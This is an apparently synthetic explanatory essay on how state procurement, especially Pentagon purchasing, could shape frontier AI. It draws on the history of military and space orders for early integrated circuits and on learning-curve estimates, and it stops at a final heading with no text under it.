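# How state procurement could reshape the pace and direction of frontier AI

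## How a government buyer can shape a technology

Procurement is a government's purchase of goods or services for its own use, from guided missiles to landscaping. The US federal government spent more than $750 billion on procurement contracts in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). About 60% of that came from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

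Purchases on that scale can change the technology being bought. The usual example is the integrated circuit, or chip, a circuit with all components on one piece of semiconductor. In the early 1960s, US military and space programmes bought nearly every chip that industry made, and prices fell about twentyfold in six years. It is much less obvious whether military orders could do something similar for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them), because private customers already buy far more of it than armed forces do.

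### Buying, funding, subsidising, regulating

A government can influence AI by buying it, funding research, subsidising companies or regulating them. It buys when it pays for its own staff to use a chatbot, as US agencies can under an agreement between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates common purchases for the whole federal government. It funds research when it gives a university laboratory a grant to study how AI models work. It subsidises when it lets any company deduct part of its research spending from its taxes. It regulates when it requires every developer to test a model before release, including developers that sell nothing to public bodies.

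*Public Procurement as an Innovation Policy* (Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo, 2023) sorts innovation policies by whether they act on inputs or outputs. Grants and research tax credits make the inputs to innovation cheaper, while purchases and some regulations raise the reward for the output. A purchase also leaves the state more control than a grant does, because officials keep the right to decide which projects go ahead.

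Procurement and research funding partly overlap. Agencies buy research as well as products, and roughly a third of the $130 billion annual US federal research budget is spent through some form of procurement. Under its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, for example, the Pentagon used its research budget to pay for prototypes.

### Volume, certainty, specification, choice of supplier

A government buyer can shape a technology in four ways: by adding to sales volume, guaranteeing future sales, specifying what the product must do, and choosing who supplies it.

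The simplest way for a government to shape a technology is to buy a lot of it. More sales spread the cost of research over more units, and manufacturers also gain practice, which tends to lower the cost of each unit (the learning curve). Chiappinelli and colleagues add that a government willing to be an early user takes on some of the risk of an unproven product. What the supplier learns from serving the government then helps it sell to others (a spillover).

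A firm promise to buy can lead a supplier to invest before it delivers anything. In an advance purchase of vaccines, governments promise to buy a set number of doses at a set price, provided the vaccine works and the doses arrive on time. In return, the company commits to building the factory before regulators have authorised the vaccine. An anchor buyer is a customer whose orders are large and certain enough for suppliers to build capacity around them. Large orders alone are not enough, because few firms will build a plant for orders that may disappear next year.

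A buyer can also shape a technology through the specification, its written statement of what a product must do (a performance specification) or how the supplier must make it (a design specification). Elvira Uyarra gives an example of a performance specification in the Economics Observatory article *Is public procurement the missing lever for UK industrial strategy*. Britain's Department for Transport wanted to remove the barriers that disabled and older passengers met when booking assistance, so it ran a competition that named the problem but didn't prescribe a system. Every train company in Great Britain now uses the winning firm's service. Uyarra warns that when tenders are over-specified, firms may innovate only up to the required standard.

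A first public contract can be worth more to a young firm than another research grant, because investors and other customers see it as a sign of quality. Chiappinelli and colleagues cite a study of US Department of Energy awards to small businesses, which found that winning one about doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. But a government's choice of supplier can also entrench established suppliers. Eight of the ten largest suppliers to Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2024/25 had been in the top ten a decade earlier. Buyers who worry about dependence sometimes insist on a second source, an additional supplier of the same or an interchangeable product.

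### What gives a buyer power

All four effects depend on how much the supplier needs the customer. A little arithmetic makes the point. Say the government accounts for a share *s* of a company's revenue, and the company earns the same margin on every sale. The government demands a change to a product that all customers share, and the change would drive away a fraction *d* of the other business. Refusing loses *s* of total revenue, and accepting loses *d*(1 − *s*). So the company should accept only if

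*d* < *s* / (1 − *s*).

If *s* is 90%, the right-hand side is 9, so the company would be better off accepting the change even if it lost every other customer. If *s* is 2%, it should refuse any change that would make it lose more than about 2% of its other sales.

The 2% is a real figure. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement had a headline value of $200 million, which was 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that the company then claimed, as Breaking Defense reported in *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). (The formula is crude. A company can sometimes build a separate version for the government, in which case only the engineering cost counts against the deal. It may also value the prestige, or fear what else a government can do to it.)

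A dispute in 2026 tested whether AI suppliers can do without the government's business. In late February, a public conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended in what Fortune (2026) described as the apparent cancellation of the company's contracts with the Pentagon and the rest of the federal government. Anthropic still took in $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and third-quarter figures from the research firm Sacra imply revenue of about $17 billion in those three months alone. The company could manage without the contracts, at least commercially. The Pentagon could also manage without Anthropic, up to a point, since OpenAI announced its own new agreement on the day the dispute came to a head. A buyer with several capable suppliers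 can replace any one of them, even if it cannot force any of them to comply.

### What frontier AI costs to make

Developing a frontier model is mostly a fixed cost. The company pays for researchers and for long runs on thousands of processors, and the bill is the same whether a thousand people or a billion then use the result. After that comes a cost for each use, because a data centre has to run the model for every request. Both kinds of spending go largely on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. If *F* is the fixed cost, *q* the number of uses and *c* the cost of one use, then

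average cost per use = *F*/*q* + *c*.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and one cent per use to run, and is used a trillion times. The average cost per use, including development, is two cents. A government that adds 2% to the number of uses lowers that to 1.98 cents.

A chip maker, like an AI developer, pays for much of its work in advance, in its case design and plant. But it must then manufacture every unit, and a factory gets better at making chips by making more of them. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so an AI developer has no production run to learn from. Extra orders can still spread the upfront cost *F*, help pay for the next *F*, or give engineers more practice at running models cheaply, but these effects differ from what a factory gains from a longer run.

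The cost per use, *c*, is not small either, unlike that of ordinary software. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to Sacra, another $9.863 billion in the third quarter. Sacra cautions that these sums cover more than answering customers' requests, so they do not show the cost per use on its own. Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, which would mean direct costs of about 56 cents per dollar of sales. The cost per use can also rise with demand. Anthropic attributed its weaker third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

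Fixed costs, meanwhile, exceed income. Almazora (2026) reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025 in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The $518 billion in that title is so far above the current year's expense that most of it must fall in later years. An anchor buyer would have to underwrite commitments of that length.

### How the Pentagon buys

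Most Pentagon purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which allows several types of contract. These types differ mainly in who pays when the work costs more than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays. In the Congressional Research Service's example, an agency agrees to pay $100 million for new cybersecurity software. If the work costs $90 million, the contractor keeps $10 million, and if it costs more than $100 million, the contractor takes the loss. Under a cost-plus contract, the government covers the allowable costs and adds a fee. A contractor with an estimated cost of $10 million and a fixed fee of $2 million collects the same fee whether the work costs more or less than estimated, so it has little reason to economise.

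Cost-plus contracts suit work that nobody can price in advance. Chiappinelli and colleagues estimate that they make up about 80% of the federal research contracts above $1 million that agencies award each year. The rules forbid them for commercial products, so an agency cannot buy an ordinary AI subscription that way. It is unclear which contract type serves the buyer better. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, analysed 21 weapon programmes and found that contract type made no difference to how well they kept to cost and schedule.

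A third route, the "other transaction agreement", falls outside the usual procurement rules. The two sides negotiate their own terms, which appeals to technology companies that do not want to set up government-style cost accounting. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototypes through such agreements in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). If a prototype from a competitively awarded agreement succeeds, officials can place a production order without a new competition. The choice of the first supplier therefore matters more than the value of the first agreement suggests. Oversight of costs is weaker under these agreements, and GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many of its prototypes led to production. Even so, the Secretary of Defense made them the default for software programmes in March 2025, and MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction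 Authority* (2026) describes directives to use them more widely for commercial products.

Headline contract values can mislead under any of these arrangements. The figure in a press release is often a ceiling, the most the government may spend, and its obligations, the amount it has legally committed to pay, can be far smaller. OpenAI's $200 million agreement had $1,999,998 obligated at signing, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The same day's announcements included an aircraft electronics contract with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and under $9 million obligated. Nine months later, the federal contract record for the OpenAI agreement, as copied in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, still showed $2.0 million in obligations, and the end date had moved to June 2027. The Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets was worth up to $21.9 billion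 when signed, but by April 2025 the Army had cut the programme back and obligated about $1.4 billion.

Congress adds further uncertainty because it appropriates most defence money year by year. An official can sign a contract with options running to 2030, but a later Congress has to fund them. Chiappinelli and colleagues cite theoretical work from 1994 in which multi-year contracts give suppliers more reason to innovate and cut costs. A contract with a ceiling, a small first payment and annual funding votes is a poor substitute, and a company deciding whether to build a data centre would be unwise to count the ceiling as income.

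### Does demand produce innovation?

The case for using procurement to spur technology rests on an older idea, "demand-pull", which holds that firms innovate because customers want something. The rival view, "technology-push", holds that advances in science and engineering are the main driver. By the 1970s several studies of individual firms had concluded that demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and writers on government policy quoted them widely.

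Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, re-examined those studies and judged many of the conclusions invalid. Their main complaint was that the studies used the word "demand" too loosely. In economics it means roughly how much buyers will purchase at each price, but the studies had stretched it to include many influences that belonged elsewhere. The studies also asked different questions, so their results did not add up to one finding, and several looked at how products spread rather than how they were invented. Some had selected their cases by outcome, which is a serious flaw because any innovation that succeeded must have met some demand. Such a sample leaves out wants that nobody managed to satisfy, such as armies' wish to see in the dark during the centuries before anyone could build a night-vision device.

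Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand was necessary but not sufficient for innovation, and that the supply of knowledge was just as important. They worried that a pure demand theory would give governments an excuse to cut basic research. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) still found the studies as a whole inconclusive.

Newer work looks at procurement directly and finds positive but modest results. In 2009, Germany changed its rules to let agencies make innovation a criterion in tenders. Chiappinelli and colleagues report that winning such a tender had a robust but small effect on a firm's innovation, mostly incremental, while ordinary tenders had no detectable effect. Uyarra's review of the literature is more favourable, finding that the effects often exceed those of comparable supply-side support. Much of the variation seems to come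 from how programmes are designed. When the US Air Force let small firms propose their own technologies, winners went on to raise more venture capital and file more patents, but winners in its conventional programme, where the Air Force specified the topic, did not.

These gains come largely from small firms short of money. In a study of environmentally friendly procurement, the effect on larger firms was not statistically significant. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the evidence to AI, where a supplier can have $17 billion of revenue in a quarter.

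Large military purchases of frontier AI raise four questions. Would they speed up progress, or only add a little to already enormous demand? Would they change its direction by leading companies to build models for military tasks that other customers do not need? Could a buyer use its contracts to make models safer, or might it use them to loosen safeguards? Would the orders concentrate the industry in the few companies that win them, or keep more competitors in business?

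## Missile and space orders for the first integrated circuits

Two American companies invented the integrated circuit independently. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working version in 1958, but someone had to connect its parts by hand with fine gold wire. The following year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian firm, worked out how to lay the connections onto the chip as a pattern of metal, which made mass production practical.

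Early chips were fairly slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as separate transistors that could do the same job, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. Aerospace engineers were willing to pay more because chips were small and used little power, and on some rockets each pound of payload required a ton of fuel.

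### The Apollo computer

One of the first customers was the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which designed the guidance computer for the Navy's Polaris missile. In 1959 the Navy let the laboratory order 64 of Kilby's circuits at $1,000 each to test in that computer. Texas Instruments built them by hand and delivered them in late 1962, too late for Polaris. By then the laboratory had a NASA contract to design the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and Fairchild was selling chips.

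According to EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon*, the laboratory bought 100 gates from Fairchild on 27 February 1962 for $43.50 each. Gates are the simple switching circuits from which designers build a computer's logic. On 25 April the laboratory bought 200 more at $29.10 each, a third less, and five weeks later it ordered another 1,000.

These first two orders came to about $10,000, far too little to have caused the price cut. Fairchild had announced its first chip in March 1961 and shipped the laboratory's orders within days. Eldon Hall, who led the computer's design, concluded in his notes to *Integrated Circuits in the Apollo Guidance Computer* that the company already had the parts in stock. So Fairchild had started making chips before Apollo was a customer, though it surely had military buyers in mind.

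In November 1962 Hall asked NASA for permission to build the whole computer from integrated circuits, and NASA agreed the next month. An engineer at Raytheon, which would manufacture the computer, had calculated that the circuits would not work under worst-case conditions, and statisticians predicted too many failures. Hall also decided to use a single type of gate for all the computer's logic. He explained in *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) that this let the laboratory buy one part in large numbers from several makers and prove its reliability quickly.

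The first version of the computer, Block I, contained about 4,100 chips. Laws (2019), in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, puts total purchases for it at nearly 200,000 chips, averaging $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. By the end of September 1965, Raytheon and the laboratory had completed only fourteen of these computers, which would have contained fewer than 60,000 chips. Many of the others were presumably used in tests, kept as spares or part of rejected batches.

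Fairchild struggled to fill the orders. Its process included a long, very hot furnace step that damaged the silicon, and too few of the finished chips worked. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested epitaxy, a method the industry had recently developed for transistors that grows a fresh layer of silicon on the wafer. Laws reports that the yield of working chips rose more than 25-fold. When Hall ordered from other makers, only Transitron delivered on time. The laboratory cancelled one order with Texas Instruments in November 1963 because nothing had arrived.

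The production line depended heavily on the laboratory's orders. When the laboratory bought none of these gates between June and October 1964, the manufacturer shut the line down. Hall reports that after production restarted, quality was erratic in several batches until customers' complaints led the manufacturer to correct it.

The second version, Block II, flew on all the crewed missions and used more than 800,000 chips in total. By July 1965, when Raytheon received the design, the leading chip makers were losing interest in Apollo because commercial demand had grown so large. Burroughs, a computer manufacturer, planned to buy 20 million chips of a newer family from Fairchild, about twenty times what Apollo bought for both versions together. Philco, which was trying to get back into semiconductors, offered a lower price and a dedicated production line, and made most of the Block II chips.

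### Minuteman II

In 1962 the Air Force wanted its Minuteman missile to fly farther without losing payload or reliability. A new propulsion system would have required a major development programme. Autonetics, the North American Aviation division responsible for the guidance system, proposed saving weight in the electronics instead. According to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, Autonetics compared three ways of miniaturising the electronics and chose integrated circuits for the new model, Minuteman II.

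Texas Instruments won a contract in 1962 to design 22 custom circuits for the missile, and Clevite and Westinghouse developed others. For Apollo, Hall had begun with a gate from Fairchild's catalogue that any computer maker could buy, whereas Autonetics paid for new designs to suit one weapon.

By 1965 the Minuteman program had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer of chips, and BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported a $16 million order from North American Aviation in April of that year. That order was worth about a fifth of all the chips the US industry shipped in 1965, and roughly three times what the laboratory had spent on Block I. Smaller government purchases included chips for a NASA satellite, the Interplanetary Monitoring Probe, which carried the first integrated circuits into orbit in 1963.

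### Output, prices and the government's share

The figures that historians usually cite for the whole market come from the economist John Tilton, who published them in 1971.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Average price per chip | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 15 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 35 | 85% |
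| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 57 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 78 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 98 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 115 | 37% |

Dividing the value of shipments by the average price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Government purchases grew every year, but the government's share fell because private purchases grew much faster, from almost nothing in 1962 to $197 million in 1968.

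Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper, prints the same shipments and shares, and so does *History of Computer Communications*. Both tables go back to Tilton, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Slomovic notes that Tilton estimated the shares for 1962, 1963 and 1964. He could calculate them from a Commerce Department survey of shipments only from 1965, so the data are weakest for the years when the government mattered most.

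Other estimates from the time differ. In June 1964 Noyce expected military and space customers to buy more than 95% of that year's chips. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), drawing on industry figures, put the military share of 1964 sales at about 65%, with 33% going to industrial users and less than 2% to consumer products. Tilton's 85% falls between the two. For 1965, a table of end uses in Mowery (2011), *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, gives the government share as 55%, compared with Tilton's 72%.

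These sources give nearly the same totals for the industry's chip sales. Electronics World put 1964 sales at $40 million, almost the same as Tilton, and Mowery's total for 1965 is identical to Tilton's. The sources must differ mostly in how they classified the customers. Tilton's government share includes NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Aviation Agency. A manufacturer answering a trade survey might not have called a sale for a Moon landing "military", and it might have put a sale to a computer company under "industrial" without knowing that the computer was for the Air Force. Both classifications would lower the military figure.

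There may also be a statistical reason. Electronics World describes its 65% as an average, and firms differed widely: Varo sold 90% of its chips to the military, while Stewart-Warner sold 90% to industry. If the figure is a simple average across companies, each small firm counted as much as Texas Instruments or Fairchild, which together held half the market. It is safe to say that the government bought most of the chips made through 1965, and that its share then fell quickly.

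Tilton's prices seem sound, at least for 1964. Noyce quoted $1.50 to $1.75 per transistor for chips bought in lots of over 50,000, and said a typical chip had 12 transistors. That comes to $18 to $21 per chip, close to Tilton's average of $18.50.

The twentyfold fall is harder to interpret because the mix of products changed. According to Slomovic, military buyers paid about twice as much as private ones for semiconductor devices in the middle and late 1950s. If that premium still held for chips in 1968, the arrival of private customers would have lowered the average price by about 40% even if no individual price had changed, and the like-for-like fall would be about thirteenfold. But chips also held more components over time, so the price of a given amount of circuitry fell faster than the price of a chip.

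By the same table, the popular claim that Apollo used 60% of US chip production in 1963 looks too high for the year, though it may be right for a few months. Laws gives the 60% figure, while EEJournal says 40% "at one point". At Tilton's average price, the industry shipped about 500,000 chips in 1963. Even if Fairchild had delivered all 200,000 Block I chips that year, Apollo's share would have been 40%, and the laboratory was still buying in 1964.

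### How much credit the orders deserve

Texas Instruments funded Kilby's invention and Fairchild funded Noyce's, neither under a military contract. But Kilby knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics, and the prospect of large orders, which Mowery compares to a prize, led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in a product that would meet military needs. A government can influence research in this way before it buys anything, provided companies believe it will buy.

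The Air Force claimed much more. In the foreword to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, General Bernard Schriever attributed the "birth and explosive growth" of chips to Pentagon policy, Air Force management and a spirited response from industry. The Air Force is not the best judge of its own success, and the report acknowledges that Fairchild developed its first circuits without government support. The Air Force has a stronger claim to credit for the work at Texas Instruments that followed Kilby's demonstration. It gave the company a $1.15 million contract to design and make circuits, and later paid for work on production methods.

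Noyce, then general manager of Fairchild's semiconductor division, gave a more balanced account in 1964. He said that an initial government outlay of $2 million had grown into about $100 million of spending on research and development, and that companies had paid for much of the resulting technology themselves. He also said that military agencies provided a market, which gave suppliers a reason to finish developing the product and build the capacity to make it. Noyce had some reason to be polite about these agencies because he was selling to them, but he was also well placed to know why Fairchild had invested.

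Noyce, one of the people best informed about the industry, underestimated how soon private customers would arrive. He thought that military and space uses might still take 55% of chips in 1970, but on Tilton's figures their share was already below that in 1966.

Several historians go further than Noyce and argue that purchase orders did more for the industry than research contracts. *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises* (Ran, 2007) reviews the case for this. The military's research money went mainly to large, established companies, and some of it paid for approaches to miniaturisation that the integrated circuit soon made obsolete. Its purchases were more open to newcomers. In 1959 new firms made 69% of semiconductor sales to the military, but Mowery reports that they received only 22% of federal research contracts. An agency has to guess which idea will work when it awards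 a research contract, but it can test a product before ordering it, as Hall did.

Orders also helped suppliers in ways that grants could not. Slomovic, following the economist Richard Levin, lists high prices for the first units, which justified the initial investment, and progress payments, which brought in cash before delivery. Military users told manufacturers in detail what was going wrong. Large orders also gave factories practice, which helped lower costs. Tilton estimates that costs in the industry fell 20% to 30% each time cumulative output doubled.

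The evidence that orders mattered more than research contracts is limited. Mowery says only that procurement was "at least as important" as research funding. The two were hard to separate, since the Minuteman contract paid Texas Instruments to design circuits as well as supply them. By 1953 the Pentagon had also helped pay for pilot transistor production lines, so some of the chip makers' manufacturing skill came from earlier subsidies. Ran looked for company-level data on whether military contractors later did better than similar firms without contracts, and found almost none. The argument rests on industry totals and the histories of a few companies, most of them successful.

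Military volume also does not explain the whole fall in prices. Apollo's orders gave Fairchild an urgent reason to improve its yield, but the method that improved it came from transistor manufacturing. Competition probably lowered prices too. *Has a Price War Broken out in Integrated Circuits?* (Electronics, May 1964) reported that some observers believed a price war had begun. More than twenty firms were selling chips by then, and some may have cut prices to win customers before their costs had fallen.

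### What might have happened without them

Private customers began buying chips while the military still dominated the market. Zenith was using them in a hearing aid by 1964, and hearing aids soon became the main consumer use. RCA bought about half a million dollars' worth from outside suppliers for its Spectra 70 computer. These sales were small and came after two years of military buying had brought prices down.

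It is difficult to see who else would have paid for integrated circuits in 1962. By 1965 a chip could be attractive to an ordinary manufacturer on price. Electronics World gives the example of a Fairchild chip with four transistors and six resistors that sold for 99 cents. The separate parts would have cost $1.50, and the finished circuit, wired and packaged, about $6. Hall's first gates had only seven components and cost $43.50. A maker of office computers would have had to pay several times the cost of the old technology for a part with no record of reliability.

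IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers. It instead made its own hybrid circuits, which combined separately made components in one small package. Without the missile and space orders, other computer makers might have followed IBM and stayed with hybrids for some years.

Steve Leibson, writing in EEJournal, suggests that chips might have taken up to a decade longer to reach the mainstream without Hall's early support and NASA's backing. This is his opinion, and a decade seems too long if only Apollo is removed. Autonetics chose chips for Minuteman II in the same year that Hall chose them for Apollo, and its orders soon exceeded Apollo's. Even in 1962 and 1963 together, the Block I chips could have made up at most about $6 million of the $20 million that the industry shipped. Apollo's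 main contribution, which sales figures don't measure, may have been its early and very public trust in an unproven part.

Removing all the government orders is a much bigger change, since they made up $54 million of the $61 million of chips shipped from 1962 to 1964. The semiconductor industry sold nearly $1.9 billion of devices over those three years, so it could in principle have found that money itself. A company that expected a large commercial market could have sold chips at a loss until its costs came down. But its competitors would have gained from the new market without sharing the losses, and as Noyce's forecast shows, even optimists did not expect commercial demand to grow as quickly as it did.

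There is some reason to think the delay would have lasted years, not decades. The transistor is a partial precedent. Bell Laboratories invented it for the telephone network, and Slomovic finds no evidence that military demand played a significant part in the invention. It spread early into hearing aids and portable radios. By the middle of 1964 every commercial computer manufacturer was at least exploring integrated circuits, and most people in the industry expected machines built with them to be on sale by the end of 1965. Computers, like missiles, had too many separate parts and too many connections that could fail, so their makers would have wanted a solution whatever the Air Force did.

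However, nobody can tell how much of that interest in 1964 resulted from military orders, which had cut the price by more than half and produced millions of hours of evidence that chips were reliable. Other countries do not provide a clean comparison either. Britain cut back its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s while the United States expanded its own, but the two also differed in how they awarded research money and the size of their electronics industries. A military customer was also among the first in Britain, where Ferranti made one of Europe's first families of chips for the Royal Navy in 1961.

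Missile and space orders mattered most between 1962 and 1964, when integrated circuits worked but cost too much for almost anyone else. General-purpose frontier AI models already have private customers, so military orders today do not have to make up for a similar lack of demand. They could still do so for a military application that private customers do not want, or for a new kind of AI system that is too expensive or unreliable for commercial use.

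## How learning curves turn volume into lower prices

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane in a given factory falls in a regular way as the factory builds more of them. Economists have since applied the same relation to many other products, usually with prices in place of costs, because few companies publish what their products cost to make. If *P* is the price, *Q* is cumulative output (everything made so far, not only this year's production), and *a* and *b* are constants, then

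*P* = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*).

Doubling *Q* multiplies the price by 2^(−*b*). Each doubling therefore lowers the price by the same percentage, which is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*).

Wright found that the cost of an aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, the 200th plane costs a fifth less than the 100th, and the 400th a fifth less than the 200th. Each doubling requires as many units as all earlier production, so an order that greatly lowers the cost of a new product may barely lower the cost of an established one.

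### The learning rate for early chips

Tilton's figures for the chip market are enough to estimate the learning rate. Cumulative output, summed from annual shipments, rose from 80,000 chips in 1962 to 244 million in 1968, a 3,050-fold increase, or about 11.6 doublings. Over the same years the average price fell from $50 to $2.33, or about 4.4 halvings. So *b* is 4.4/11.6, or about 0.38, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.38), or about 23%.

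| Years | Doublings of cumulative output | Fall in average price | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | 2.9 | 37% | 15% |
| 1963–64 | 2.3 | 41% | 21% |
| 1964–65 | 2.1 | 55% | 31% |
| 1965–66 | 1.8 | 39% | 25% |
| 1966–67 | 1.4 | 34% | 26% |
| 1967–68 | 1.1 | 30% | 27% |
| 1962–68 | 11.6 | 95% | 23% |

The 23% estimate uses only the first and last years, but a line fitted through all seven years gives almost the same rate, 24%. Starting in 1964 raises the rate to 27%. If the like-for-like price fall was only thirteenfold, the rate drops to about 20%.

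Earlier estimates for chips of that period are similar. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, cite a Federal Trade Commission study that found 24% for digital circuits between 1964 and 1972. They traced the figure most writers repeat, 28%, to a Commerce Department calculation that used annual industry totals from an investment bank's newsletter and didn't control for anything else that might have lowered prices.

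The rate also depends on what one counts as a unit. Slomovic shows a curve for 1970s memory chips in which the price per bit of storage, not per chip, fell 32% with each doubling.

Taken at face value, the chip curve shows why early orders can count for so much. Suppose the government had bought no chips, and private customers had bought exactly as many as they really did. Cumulative output at the end of 1964 would have been about 360,000 chips instead of 2.8 million. That is three doublings fewer, and it would have made the price about 2.2 times as high. But by the end of 1968, leaving out every chip the government ever bought removes less than one doubling, and the price would have been only about 24% higher. (The real effect would have been larger, since private customers would have bought fewer chips at higher prices.)

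### Yield, wafers and packaging

A chip factory doesn't make chips one at a time. It processes thin discs of silicon, called wafers, each of which holds several hundred copies of the same circuit. If *W* is the cost of processing a wafer, *N* the number of chips on it and *y* the yield (the fraction that work), then

cost per working chip = *W* / (*N* × *y*) + packaging.

Most of the learning is in *y*. To make a circuit, workers coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it through a mask, etch away the exposed parts, and heat the wafer in a furnace so that atoms of boron or phosphorus spread into the silicon. They repeat these steps several times, and each new pattern has to line up with the one below. A speck of dust or a slightly wrong temperature can ruin the circuit.

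Slomovic gives typical yields for two products of the 1970s. For a standard logic circuit that factories had been making for some time, 80% survived wafer processing, 40% of those passed the first electrical test, 90% survived assembly and 90% passed the final test, for an overall yield of 26%. For a new memory chip, the figures were 70%, 20%, 85% and 75%, for an overall yield of 9%. The manufacturer of the older product therefore got nearly three times as many chips to sell from the same number of starts.

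Irwin and Klenow describe an even wider range, with waste falling from as much as 90% early in a chip's production to under 10% later. Engineers learn from each production run what went wrong and can then adjust the furnaces, align the masks better or keep the room cleaner.

Wafer size changes *N*. When the industry moved from two-inch to four-inch wafers, the area quadrupled, and so did the number of chips from one set of processing steps. Packaging was mostly done by hand. Workers glued each chip to a metal frame and joined it to the pins with fine gold wire. Many American firms cut packaging costs by moving the work to countries with lower wages, while Japanese firms automated it.

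Much of this does not follow automatically from making more chips. A firm can buy equipment for larger wafers or open an assembly plant abroad without first having made millions of chips. Even raising yields takes deliberate effort. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to firms' work to improve yields, not to volume itself. Some of the knowledge was also specific to the place where engineers had developed the process. IBM's engineers in Burlington and Sindelfingen regularly compared what was reducing yields of the same memory chip, to keep the two plants at the same standard. A large order therefore gives a manufacturer more data and a stronger reason to improve, but the manufacturer still has to pay engineers to use that data.

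### Selling below cost

A manufacturer that expects its costs to fall may sell below its present cost to win the orders that will bring its costs down. Economists call this forward pricing.

Suppose a firm has made a million chips, its next one will cost $10, and it expects to make seven million more. That is three doublings of total output, so at a learning rate of 23% the last chip will cost about $4.60. If a customer orders one extra chip now, making it costs $10 but also moves every later chip slightly further down the learning curve, which saves about $5.40 in total. In effect, the order makes the whole run one chip longer, so its net cost to the firm is that of the last chip, about $4.60. If the customer pays $7, the firm loses $3 today but gains about $2.40 over the run.

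This depends on selling the seven million chips. A firm that doubts it will sell them has to charge closer to $10, as does one that must borrow at high interest to cover the early losses. By making the later sales more certain, an anchor buyer can therefore lower prices before any learning has taken place.

Forward pricing may explain part of the price war that some observers thought they saw in 1964. Forward pricing also makes prices an unreliable guide to costs, and so does competition. Irwin and Klenow point out that one leading firm typically introduces a new generation of memory chip and later faces up to twenty competitors. Its profit margin then shrinks, so the price can fall faster than the cost.

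### How much firms learn from each other

Irwin and Klenow tried to get around this with data on individual firms. They used quarterly sales of DRAM, a standard type of computer memory, by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no cost figures, so they inferred costs from market shares. All makers of a given chip received much the same price, and in their model a firm with a larger share must have had lower costs. The model also allowed for forward pricing.

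They found an average learning rate of 20%, with rates from 14% to 29% across chip generations. They also estimated that a firm learned about a third as much from a competitor's chip as from one of its own, whether or not the competitor was in the same country. A firm with a tenth of world output has made 10 chips for every 90 made by its rivals, and it learns about as much from those 90 as from 27 of its own. Most of its experience therefore comes from other firms, though it still learns more from the next chip if it makes that chip itself.

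A government order therefore helps the chosen supplier most but also helps its competitors, including foreign ones. Irwin and Klenow describe subsidies to domestic chip makers as partly an international public good. They could not tell how the knowledge spread between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or traded information, and some firms may have paid for the knowledge through joint ventures.

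Experience with one product noticeably helped with the next in only two of the seven cases tested. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven new firms entered successfully while five experienced ones left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so any advantage a government bought for its own industry might not last long. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later analysis of the same industry, found that learning effects were smaller once it accounted for firms making several products at once, and were strongest early in a product's life.

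In the 1960s, at least some of what chipmakers learned from military production applied directly to civilian products. According to Electronics (1964), Fairchild described its cheap industrial chips as identical to its military ones except for the range of temperatures in which they worked, so experience making one applied to the other. It is less clear how much Texas Instruments' work on custom circuits for Minuteman II taught it about making anything else.

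### Does volume cause the price to fall?

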